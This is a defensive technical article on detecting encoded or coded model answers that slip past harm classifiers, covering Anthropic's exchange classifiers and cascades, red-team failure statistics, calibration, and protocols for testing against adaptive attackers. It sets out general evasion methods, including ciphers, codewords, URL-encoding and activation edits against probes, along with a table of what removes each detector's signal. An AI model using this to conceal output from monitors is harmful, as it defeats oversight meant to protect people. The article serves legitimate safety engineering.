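An exchange classifier has much more text to process when it reads the prompt as well as the answer. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service and found that the average input had about 19,300 tokens, while the average answer had about 600. If the classifier checked the answer every 50 tokens and started from the beginning each time, it would read the input about a dozen times instead of once. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by storing the classifier's calculations for the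 prompt and reusing them at each check.

The service can hold back each batch of text until the classifier has checked it, which adds a small delay, or show the text immediately, with a small risk that the user sees up to one batch that should have been blocked.

### Thirteen failures against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by paying people, called red-teamers, to attack them. Each red-teamer looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a serious failure of the system if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with a detail score at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

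| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What judges the answer | A small model that sees only the answer | A larger model that also sees the prompt |
| Model being protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
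| Reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Refusals in real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. This matches the observed rates, but it rests on very few events. The exchange classifier had two serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older system's failure rate.

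A simple calculation shows how easily this could happen by chance. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both systems had the same true failure rate, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier's side. The chance of two or fewer doing so is

Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 2

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* failures out of 15. The three terms are about 0.015, 0.071 and 0.163, which add up to 0.25. A result at least this favourable would therefore arise about one time in four even if the exchange classifier were no better.

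The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's failure rate is wide, running from about 5% to about 210% of the older system's rate. Even if Anthropic had tripled the exchange classifier's testing and found six failures, a result like that would still occur about 9% of the time if the true rates were equal. These calculations also treat the failures as independent, so the evidence is weaker still if several of the 13 came from one person's variations on the same trick.

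The comparison is also limited because the systems protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on the classifier. The difference could favor either system, since Claude Opus 4 might refuse more attacks on its own or might be better at writing useful answers in disguise.

The change in size may matter more. The new classifier is a larger model than the answer classifier it replaced, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers resist jailbreaks better. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the larger model, and less from seeing the prompt than the comparison suggests. The larger model also accounts for the extra 50% in compute.

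Still, other evidence also favours the exchange classifier. It refused a smaller share of real traffic, so its lower failure rate did not come from blocking more ordinary conversations. Two later systems, which use a check that takes less compute to decide what an exchange classifier should read, had six serious failures in about 767,000 queries. Together with the exchange classifier's results, that makes eight in 993,000, and a difference this favourable would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But the later systems also had newer classifiers, and their red-teamers received different rewards and some different questions, so their results support the newer systems as a whole more than the use of the prompt in particular.

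The logical case for reading the prompt doesn't depend on these numbers, but the red-team results leave uncertain how often the prompt makes a difference in practice.

A builder can measure that more easily by running the same classifier twice on a fixed set of exchanges, once with the prompts and once without. The set should contain answers in invented codes, each paired with an innocent prompt for which the same answer would be normal. It should also include harmless codes like the party plan, to show whether the classifier responds to the decoded meaning or to any sign of a code. Because both runs use the same model and answers, a few hundred examples could show more about the value of the prompt than hundreds of thousands of red-team queries.

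### How Anthropic describes its later safeguards

Government testers found similar weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's classifiers. The testers got past early classifiers with ciphers, character substitutions and other disguises. They also developed a jailbreak that worked across many questions by encoding the harmful conversation. Anthropic responded to that jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking the particular attack. This is consistent with the move to an exchange classifier, although Anthropic doesn't name the new structure.

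Anthropic says the improved system can recognise and block disguised harmful content "regardless of encoding method", but gives no true-positive or false-positive rates to support this. A builder should not take the claim literally, because no classifier can recover the meaning of a code if it never receives the key. The claim is more plausible for codes that the user explains in the conversation, but even then it needs to be tested on held-out encodings.

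Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that all the company's recent frontier models have classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological uses. Fable 5 adds classifiers that respond to topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When its cybersecurity classifiers are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer, which is less frustrating than a refusal. But the change doesn't make a coded answer easier to detect, because a classifier that responds to chemistry must first recognise that a conversation apparently about gardening is really about chemistry.

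## Setting thresholds and combining detectors

Even if a detector catches 97% of concealed answers and flags only 1% of ordinary ones, whether it is good enough to block answers by itself depends on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are concealed.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose 100 answers in a million are encoded to get past the filter. The detector catches 97 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 ordinary answers. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers is encoded. A stricter detector, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, catches 90 encoded answers and flags about 500 ordinary ones. It misses seven more encoded answers but raises about 9,500 fewer false alarms.

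The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision. If π is the base rate, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

| Concealed answers per million | Precision at 97% TPR, 1% FPR | Precision at 90% TPR, 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 95% |

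If 100 in a million answers were encoded, the stricter detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.05%, a builder needs to test the detector on about 6,000 ordinary answers without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.009% takes about 33,000.

Blocking outright at a 1% false-positive rate would annoy many people. If false alarms were independent, someone receiving 100 ordinary answers would have a 63% chance of losing at least one, compared with 5% at the stricter setting. In practice, the false alarms would fall mostly on programmers, chemists and teachers, who would often lose answers, while many other users would never lose one.

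Harmless encoded answers, such as puzzle solutions and base64 lessons, make blocking even harder to justify. If a service produces 1,000 of them per million answers, a perfect detector of encoding would flag 1,100 answers, and only 100 of those (9%) would be concealing anything from the filter. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because all 1,100 are encoded. A flag should therefore normally lead to another check instead of a block.

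### How common are encoded answers?

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption. The closest published counts cover jailbreak attempts in general, or disguised prompts, rather than encoded answers.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including the large public chat sets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and labelled about 5% as jailbreak attempts. On a smaller sample, it compared the attempts with normal conversations on measures such as tokens per byte, which for English is nearly the inverse of characters per token. The differences were mostly negligible. For tokens per byte, they correspond to an AUC between about 0.43 and 0.58. If a large share of the attempts had been in cipher, tokens per byte should have separated them better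 from normal conversations.

The labels weaken that evidence. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if a program scored the user's words as toxic, so an insult could count while a request in base64 would probably pass as normal. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) probably missed encoded requests too. It found 16,854 adversarial prompts in single-exchange chats from the same two public sources, but it started from chats that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and that tool missed almost every encoded prompt in the tests by Youstra and colleagues. Public collections probably also overstate the number of attempts on a commercial service, because people try more jailbreaks where they are anonymous, as *JailbreakHunter* (2024) points out.

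Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, labelled attacks by hand, which avoids the problem with toxicity scores. They gave 48 master's students two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and found encoding or obfuscation in 139 of 1,364 conversations (10%). Only 13 of the 139 attacks succeeded, the lowest success rate among the seven families of technique. But this family also includes misspellings and synonyms, and the labels describe the students' requests rather than the model's answers. The 10% figure therefore reflects what students tried in an exercise and isn't an estimate of the base rate of encoded answers.

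Evidence from real criminals suggests that they rarely use encoding. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI coding tools and found no sophisticated encoding. Claiming to have permission was usually enough to get the model to comply. Other attackers claimed to own the target, described the work as a security competition, or split it across several sessions. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored one.

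These logs come from people who carelessly exposed them, and they concern hacking, where legitimate security work looks much like an attack. People have little reason to encode anything if a plain request works, but more when a strict filter checks the answer, as in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme on weapons questions. Sharma and colleagues report that participants in that programme tried encoding schemes, but the most successful reports mainly involved harmless-sounding rewording and very long answers.

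There is even less evidence about harmless encoding. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) includes 60 innocent prompts that resemble attacks, such as requests to convert "BINGO" to base64, spell out a treasure-hunt clue backwards and turn letters into numbers for a birthday game. The requests are believable, but a list written by researchers can't show how often people make them.

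A builder therefore has to measure the base rate on the service's own traffic. Reading a random sample is inefficient because, at the assumed rate, only about one in 10,000 answers is concealed. A better method is to run the checks that need little compute on all the traffic without acting on the results, then read a sample of the flagged answers and a smaller sample of the rest.

### Cheap checks first

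Running the checks in sequence means that no single one has to be both cheap and accurate:

1. Run the character, letter-frequency, token and language checks on every answer.
2. Decode anything that a standard decoder can handle, and give the plaintext to the harm filter.
3. Send flagged answers that don't decode to a stronger classifier, together with their prompts.
4. Decide whether to release, change or stop the answer.

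Suppose the first step catches 98% of concealed answers and flags 5% of ordinary ones. It then sends about 50,000 answers per million to the later checks. If those checks catch 92% of the concealed answers they receive and flag 1% of the ordinary ones, the sequence has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. These rates match those of the stricter detector above, although neither the first step nor the later checks could reach them alone. The builder has to measure the later checks' false-positive rate on answers that the first step flagged, because these are harder to judge than random traffic.

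The first threshold should be low, since a concealed answer that the first step misses never reaches the second. The characters-per-token filter suits this role. Zychlinski and Kainan's results imply false-positive rates of 0.4% to 1.2%, which are too high for blocking, but the filter would send at most 12,000 of every million ordinary answers to the next check.

In the first step, one positive check should be enough to flag an answer, because base64, ROT13 and Zulu each need a different check. But the false positives add up. Two independent checks with false-positive rates of 1% and 0.5% flag about 1.5% of ordinary answers if either is enough, and 0.005% if both must agree. Real checks aren't independent, since a page of code can trigger several at once, so the builder has to measure the combined false-positive rate.

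Pfister and colleagues did this for three defences in Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Blocking whenever any of the defences raised an alarm stopped 87% of the attacks but let only 62% of legitimate use through. Requiring all three to agree let 99% of legitimate use through but stopped only 15% of the attacks. They then searched every possible rule for combining the three. With equal weight on security and legitimate use, the best rule scored 0.79, against 0.75 for "any" and 0.57 for "all". A builder with three or four detectors can run the same search in moments, but should test the chosen rule on fresh data.

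A coded message such as "Water the tulips" passes every text check, so it would never reach the stronger classifier if those checks alone decided what to send there. To catch codewords, the first step also needs a detector that reads the prompt or the model's activations on every exchange.

### Anthropic's production cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems, which they call cascades. Both detect harmful content about weapons, but an encoding detector could use the same arrangement.

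In the earlier cascade, a small exchange classifier reads all the traffic and a larger one reads whatever the small one flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of their red-team examples. About 10% of traffic then goes to the second stage. The small model costs about a third as much to run as the larger one. If the larger model costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

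1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

More than three-quarters of this computing comes from the small model, because it runs on everything. The final system therefore replaces it with a probe, which adds almost no computing because it reuses activations the protected model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so average computing falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. The earlier cascade needs 27.8% as much computing as Anthropic's original pair of separate classifiers, and the final system needs 3.5%.

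The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. It combines the two scores, before their conversion to a scale from 0 to 1:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the total is −0.25, which converts to a score of 0.44. If the classifier gives 3 instead, the total is 2.45 and the score is 0.92. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to refuse a request based only on the probe's score.

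In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores exchanges without affecting what users see. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. Of every million exchanges, the probe would send on 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Those refusals include any correct ones, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The true-positive rate on real traffic is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

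In red-teaming, the earlier cascade had five serious failures in 569,000 queries and the final one had one in 198,000. At the earlier rate, about 1.7 failures would be expected in the later test, so the difference is weak evidence about which system is more secure. The evidence that the final cascade costs less is much clearer.

### What to do with a flagged answer

When a decoder works, the best response is to decode the answer and scan it again. The harm filter is then applied to the decoded content, so a bread recipe in base64 can go to the user unchanged. The system should scan both the original and the decoded text, in case only part of the answer was encoded.

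When no decoder works, the service can ask the model for the same answer in plain text and scan that. Most people lose little if they receive the plain version, but someone who asked for a cipher puzzle still needs the ciphertext. Releasing the ciphertext is risky because the model's "plaintext" may not match it. If the service also asks for the key, a program can encode the plaintext and check the result against the ciphertext. This works for a fixed substitution but not for a loose set of metaphors.

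Human review suits small numbers of difficult cases. At two minutes per case, reviewing the stricter detector's 590 flags per million answers would take about 20 hours, while reviewing the other detector's 10,100 would take more than 330. Review is also too slow for a live chat, so it is more useful for deciding whether to restrict an account or finding out why a detector keeps making the same mistake. To understand an invented code, reviewers need to read the prompt as well as the answer, which intrudes more on users' privacy than reading an isolated string.

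A stricter rule, used in data loss prevention, is to block anything that can't be inspected. For example, a company may hold an outgoing email because its scanner can't open a password-protected attachment. Applied to chat, this rule would stop strings that look random and don't decode, including many private ciphers. It would also stop file hashes and encryption keys, which don't decode into readable text either. It would miss codewords, because a sentence that uses "tulips" to mean something else is still readable text and would pass inspection.

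The rule makes more sense for a service with a narrow purpose. A bank's customer-service bot has little reason to write base64, so blocking base64 would inconvenience few people. Narrow services may also be easier to defend in general. In Gandalf, a weak instruction to protect the password stopped 20–38% of attackers when the chatbot was a general assistant, but 34–81% when it was restricted to summarising or to one topic. The builder of a general service could apply the rule only to conversations that another classifier has already linked to a dangerous subject.

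A service can also respond to repeated flags. Pfister and colleagues found that ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of the successful attacks that got past every defence on the final attempt. If 1% of the answers to an ordinary user are falsely flagged, the chance of three or more flags in 20 independent answers is about 0.1%. But if a teacher's questions about ciphers raise false alarms 26% of the time, that chance is over 90%. Repeated flags from the same harmless lesson shouldn't count as separate evidence of an attack.

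### Calibrating on tasks that resemble encoding

The 26% comes from Gandalf, where Pfister and colleagues turned on all the defences, used GPT-4 as the chatbot, and measured a false-positive rate of 1.9% on ordinary prompts and 26.3% on innocent prompts that resemble attacks. A simple text-matching check by itself also wrongly flagged 26.3% of the second set, while the other two main defences each flagged 3.5%. These defences protect a password, so the rates don't carry over to a detector of encoding, but one crude check can clearly cause many false positives for a whole group of users.

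An overall average would hide the problem, because if 1% of prompts resembled attacks, the combined false-positive rate would be only about 2.1%. A builder should therefore report the rates on random traffic and on encoding-related tasks separately, and set a limit for each. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits: at most 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on longer WildChat conversations, a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single WildChat prompts, and at most 5 points of added false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

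Revankar and colleagues recommend calibrating a probe on 100 to 500 harmless examples from the service itself, including tasks about encoding. They attribute most high false-positive rates to leaving those tasks out. Adding them can greatly reduce false positives, as it did on Mistral-7B, but it raises the threshold, so the probe misses more concealed answers. The builder therefore has to measure the true-positive rate again afterwards.

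A few hundred examples are enough to reveal a bad threshold but too few to set one for heavy traffic. Of Revankar and colleagues' 500 ordinary answers, 1.5% exceeded their threshold, a rate that would cause about 15,000 false alarms per million similar answers. A false-positive rate of 0.05% requires a threshold at the 99.95th percentile of scores for ordinary answers. A sample of 500 is too small to estimate that percentile, because 0.05% of 500 is only a quarter of one answer. In a sample of 20,000, ten answers would score above the threshold, which is enough for a rough estimate.

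Public chats are a useful starting point for calibration, but the refusal rate changes on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both their separate classifiers and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Another service could just as easily see its rate rise, especially if many of its users write code. A shadow deployment can measure the change before any users are refused.

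### Window length

A short window finds a short message sooner, but its score is less steady than a long window's. The right length depends on the measurement. Revankar and colleagues' probe averages over five tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs with a window of 16. Measuring letter frequencies takes about 100 letters, which is nearly 60 tokens if the text has as many letters per token as the Caesar cipher passage described earlier. A service that uses all of these should give each its own window and threshold.

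Since longer answers contain more windows that could trigger a false alarm, the calibration set should match the lengths of real answers.

The calculation should match too. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight:

*eₜ* = α*zₜ* + (1 − α)*eₜ*₋₁

Here *zₜ* is the latest token's score and α sets how quickly older scores fade. The program stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. With α at 2/17, a common equivalent of a 16-token window, a jump in the scores from 0 to 4 brings this average to about 1.9 after five tokens and 3.5 after 16, compared with 1.25 and 4 for the plain average. The same threshold would therefore stop some answers earlier and others later, or not at all, so a builder should set it using the average that will run in the service.

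### Stopping an answer partway through

When a service shows text as the model writes it, one false alarm is enough to end a harmless answer, so the false-positive rate has to be counted per answer, not per token. In a cascade, the first check can pause the display instead of ending the answer, and the text continues if the second check clears it. At the final Anthropic system's escalation rate, only about 5.5% of exchanges would be paused.

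The detector also has to handle text that is still being generated. A base64 string may arrive a few characters at a time, so the decoder should convert complete groups of four and wait for the rest. If the service displays each piece immediately, the user may see most of a short message before the run reaches the detector's minimum length. To avoid this, the service can hold back a small buffer, which for base64 should be at least as long as the shortest run the detector will decode.

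A correct flag helps only if the rest of the software acts on it. In Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues traced it to the software fault mentioned earlier, which let through up to 128 tokens after a flag. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 128 tokens hold about 600 characters of plain English, or about 270 in a Caesar cipher. Codewords don't need the extra tokens that a cipher does, so 128 tokens could hold a full paragraph of instructions written in them.

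Testing the classifier on stored answers could not have found this error. To look for similar faults, a builder can set the filter to always flag a harmless test phrase, have the model write that phrase in the middle of a long answer, and count the characters that reach the user's device after the flag. The test should cover every way an answer can leave the service, including saved chat histories and downloaded files.

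## Testing detectors against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of encoded answers tests a detector only on encodings that somebody has already thought of. An attacker who gets blocked can try another encoding, and one who knows how the detector works can choose an encoding to evade it. A good test has to include attackers who adapt in these ways. It also has to count an attack as successful only if the answer is useful to the attacker, because many answers that get past a detector are not.

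### When has an attack succeeded?

An attack succeeds if three things are true of the same answer:

- The detector doesn't flag it.
- The user can convert it back to plaintext.
- The plaintext is still accurate.

Testers should count the answers that meet all three conditions, because separate rates for each condition can mislead. Revankar and colleagues made 120 attempts to get a model to leak an encoded password or key past their probe. The probe flagged 49 of them, so by that measure it missed 59% of the attacks. But only six of the 120 answers contained a correctly encoded secret, and the probe flagged all six, so no attack succeeded.

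Accuracy is the hardest condition to check. Few testers can tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work, and nobody should have to produce such instructions to find out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the results. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

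tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. If a model normally gets 80% right but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is the 20-point drop divided by 80, or 25%.

Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs, which triggered the models' safety training. Because the odd wording might itself cause mistakes, they wrote a second version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version. A test of encoded answers needs a similar control. For example, the tester could ask for an equally complicated format that is still readable, to separate mistakes caused by encoding from mistakes caused by following complicated instructions.

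Testing an encoding detector is simpler than testing a harm filter, because the model doesn't have to refuse anything. The tester can ask ordinary chemistry or history questions, have the model encode its answers, and check how many answers are correct and which ones the detector flags.

When the encoded text is prose, "the user can convert it back" should allow for some wrong characters. If a model encodes each character correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a 134-character message has about a 0.1% chance (0.95¹³⁴) of being perfect, yet most people could read a message with one wrong letter in twenty. Requiring an exact match is right for a password, but it would make an attack on a text filter look much weaker than it is.

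### A test protocol

1. Fix the detector and its thresholds, and report the false-positive rate at those settings. Attackers should write their attempts after this point, as Revankar and colleagues did.
2. Measure how accurately the model answers the test questions in plaintext.
3. Keep whole families of encodings out of the detector's training data, and let the attackers invent their own.
4. Run the test at several levels of knowledge. Some attackers should know only that a detector exists, some should know how it works, and some should have a copy to run themselves.
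5. Give feedback after each attempt. A real user at least finds out whether the answer arrived, and someone with a copy of the detector would also get its score.
6. State the budget in attempts, hours, money and computing power, and describe the attackers' skills.
7. Convert every answer that gets through into plaintext, using only the information that the user would have, and mark it by the same standard as the plaintext answers.
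8. Report the share of attempts that meet all three conditions, for each family of encodings, and how long the first success took.

Whoever converts the text should not see the correct answer first, because someone who knows it may fill in gaps that the user could not.

The budget matters because a small success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If none of 120 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 2.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the method also works on other questions, the attacker can reuse it or share it.

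Anthropic's red-teaming programme is a useful model for setting budgets and rewards. Cunningham and colleagues paid up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the eight target questions it answered, and later added a bonus for more detailed answers. They also improved the quality of the submissions by replacing four of the questions and giving participants the old ones for practice, along with the marking criteria.

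The final system faced about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour, so a budget stated only in attempts could make the effort look larger than it was. The researchers also excluded participants who had 5% or less of their requests refused by the classifiers, because some of them may have been using the access for other purposes. Including them would have made the failure rate per attempt look lower.

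Even a large bounty programme tests a system only against the people who take part. No participant found a jailbreak of Anthropic's earlier cascade that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether these jailbreaks involved encoded answers. They report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but don't say whether the same experts tried to find one.

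### What each detector depends on

Every detector relies on a particular signal, and an attacker who removes that signal usually has to accept some cost.

| Detector | What it relies on | What removes the signal | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding base64 or hexadecimal | A public rule and a readable result | A rule that no standard decoder covers | The model has to follow an unfamiliar rule, and the text still looks odd to other checks |
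| Letter frequencies | Unusual letters or letter pairs | Ordinary words in ordinary proportions | The attacker needs a code made of real words, and a key |
| Characters per token | Words that break into short pieces | Text made of common words | The same as for letter frequencies |
| Perplexity | Text that the scoring model predicts badly | Predictable text, which includes some ciphertext | Sometimes almost none |
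| Language check | A list of languages that the harm filter handles well | An answer in one of those languages | The harm filter can judge the answer |
| Text classifier | Resemblance to the encodings in its training data | An unfamiliar family of encodings | Trial and error, and perhaps some accuracy |
| Probe | Activations while the model encodes | Encoding outside the monitored model, or retraining of the model | The attacker needs access to tools or fine-tuning |
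| Exchange classifier | A key or hint in the conversation | A code taught somewhere else | The model must have learned the code beforehand |

Many of these changes help the text evade one detector but make it easier for another to catch. A private letter cipher gets past a base64 decoder but produces unusual letter patterns and short tokens. Codewords keep the letters and tokens normal but usually need a key in the prompt, which is part of an exchange classifier's input. Combining detectors should therefore leave the attacker fewer encodings, and those that remain may be harder for the model to use.

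This is a good argument for using several detectors, but there is little direct evidence for it. Revankar and colleagues' attackers faced only a probe, and Anthropic's red-teamers faced classifiers for harmful content. A builder should run the protocol on the complete system as well as on each part, because the detectors may all miss the same encoding.

### How much accuracy does encoding cost?

Claude Opus 4's losses under Cunningham and colleagues' two jailbreaks, described earlier, are larger than the raw scores suggest. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The last column measures the loss from that baseline:

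| Condition | Accuracy | Jailbreak tax | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question and answer | 74.2% | – | – |
| One attack | 32.3% | 56% | 85% |
| The other attack | 49% | 34% | 51% |

Under the more damaging attack, the model did only slightly better than guessing. But both attacks also scattered the request, so the table can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from disguising the answer. Neither attack used a code that depends on the prompt, and such codes may affect accuracy quite differently. Accuracy on four-option questions is also a poor guide to how well a model would write a page of instructions in cipher.

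Nikolić and colleagues found an even wider range, from one jailbreak that cut accuracy in mathematics by 92% to others that reduced it by almost nothing. How often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear connection with how accurate the answers were, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. None of their eight attacks used a cipher. The closest was translating the prompt into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%.

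Nikolić and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax stayed similarly high for most attacks. This suggests that size alone does not reduce the tax. The result is weaker evidence about newer models, which differ in training as well as size and have become much better at working with ciphers.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for decoding from early 2025. The researchers showed each model three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, then asked it to decode another message. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 45% of 2,358 problems exactly right, including 83% of the ROT13 problems but only 2% of the Vigenère ones. The test is harder than an attacker's task in that the models had to work out the rule from examples, but easier in that they only had to decode a message, not solve a problem and write the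 solution in cipher.

The best current models decode ciphers far better than those tested in *CipherBank*, but results from 2026 show that not all recent models do. In the *Rashid* test, GPT-5.1 could barely decode anything without a key. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), GPT-6 Sol recovered 94.2% of instructions under layered ciphers, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered 36.0% and Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered none.

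Invented word codes may be harder for models to learn from examples. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested six models on tasks rewritten with substitutions. The models did better with reversible substitutions than with irreversible ones, which suggests they were partly decoding the text. The advantage was consistent across four datasets but small. An attacker can state the rule openly, which should make the code easier for the model to follow but also gives an exchange classifier more evidence.

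None of these experiments measures how accurately a 2026 model answers difficult questions in cipher. Simple encodings probably reduce accuracy less than they used to, partly because many current models reason at length before they answer. If a model solves the problem in plain English and encodes only the result, encoding may introduce spelling mistakes but shouldn't make the reasoning worse. The plaintext answer may also appear in the reasoning, where the provider can scan for it.

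A builder can measure how much encoding degrades the current model's answers by asking it the same harmless questions in plaintext and in several encodings, and should repeat the test with each new model. Before testing a model, it would be unwise to rely on encoding to make its answers worse.

Better code-breaking also helps defenders. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved an 1809 code in six hours. That is much too slow to check a live chat, but a similar method could help reviewers decode a suspicious answer afterwards.

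### Adaptive attacks on the probe

Revankar and colleagues tested their probe against adaptive attackers on Qwen-7B, trying 24 strategies on five secrets each. None of the 120 attempts succeeded, but this is limited evidence that the probe resists such attackers, because the model produced only six usable encoded answers. The probe caught all six, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%.

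Even those six answers overstate the amount of evidence. In at least three, the secret was URL-encoded, which changes only certain special characters. These secrets contained none, so encoding left them unchanged. The probe flagged these answers at its normal threshold of 0.307, but missed three at a higher threshold of 0.405, which Revankar and colleagues set to reduce false alarms on harmless encoding tasks. They reasonably argue that a simple search for the secret should catch such cases. But excluding them leaves at most three answers that test whether the probe can detect a changed message from an adaptive attacker.

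Revankar and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller Qwen-1.5B, which has weaker safety training. The probe flagged 99 of the 120 attempts, but again only seven answers contained a correctly encoded secret. Two of those seven got past the probe, both URL-encodings that left the secret unchanged. The researchers conclude that using a model with less safety training doesn't help the attacker. That may be right, but a small model that encoded only seven secrets correctly is weak evidence about more capable models.

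They also tried attacks that need more access or more attempts:

- An automated search looked for extra prompt text that would lower the probe's score. It got below the threshold within 50 steps on three models, but none of the five encodings was recoverable. Recovery appears to have been zero throughout the 300-step search, so the experiment doesn't show that lowering the score is what destroyed the messages.
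- In another test, the model wrote up to 50 answers to the same prompt and the attacker kept the one with the lowest score. Only 7–13% of the chosen answers were recoverable, and none of these escaped the probe.
- Revankar and colleagues also altered the activations directly. Removing most of the variation linked to encoding left the AUC at 1.000. In a related test, however, changes of 6–17% allowed evasion for four of nine families. An ordinary user can't edit a provider's activations, so this matters mainly if the attacker controls the model.

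Revankar and colleagues observed the link between a lower score and a ruined message within these budgets, and they do not claim that it always holds. They did not test more than 50 answers per prompt, search methods that learn from the scores alone, or long reasoning before the encoded answer. They also did not test whether someone could fine-tune the model to encode without triggering the probe. A company that sells fine-tuning should test this before relying on a probe, because its customers can change the model that the probe monitors.

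A better version of the experiment would start with a model that encodes harmless messages reliably. If the detector missed none of 300 recoverable messages, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall from 39% to about 1%. The attackers should also be able to revise their prompts after each result, since a fixed list of 24 strategies covers only part of what an adaptive attacker can do.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

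Several proofs show that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch everything. Some of those assumptions don't fit a person using a chat service.

Glukhov and colleagues' proof, described earlier, works only if the model can apply any reversible rule the user gives it. They acknowledge that models in 2023 made too many mistakes to do this, but argue that a model with a tool for running code could. This now looks realistic. In *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, Schneier (2026) quotes an account of the model writing its own simulator of the Enigma cipher machine and the software to search for the key. A model that can do this can also run a cipher on its own answer. However, it would normally have to pass the plaintext to the program, and the provider can scan it there.

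Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to answers that contain programs. The theorem implies that no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted, unless all behaviour is permitted or none is. It applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly hold for real ones, though checking programs is hard in practice too. A filter can still reject every program it can't verify, but this produces false positives, and a service that writes a lot of code could not accept many of them.

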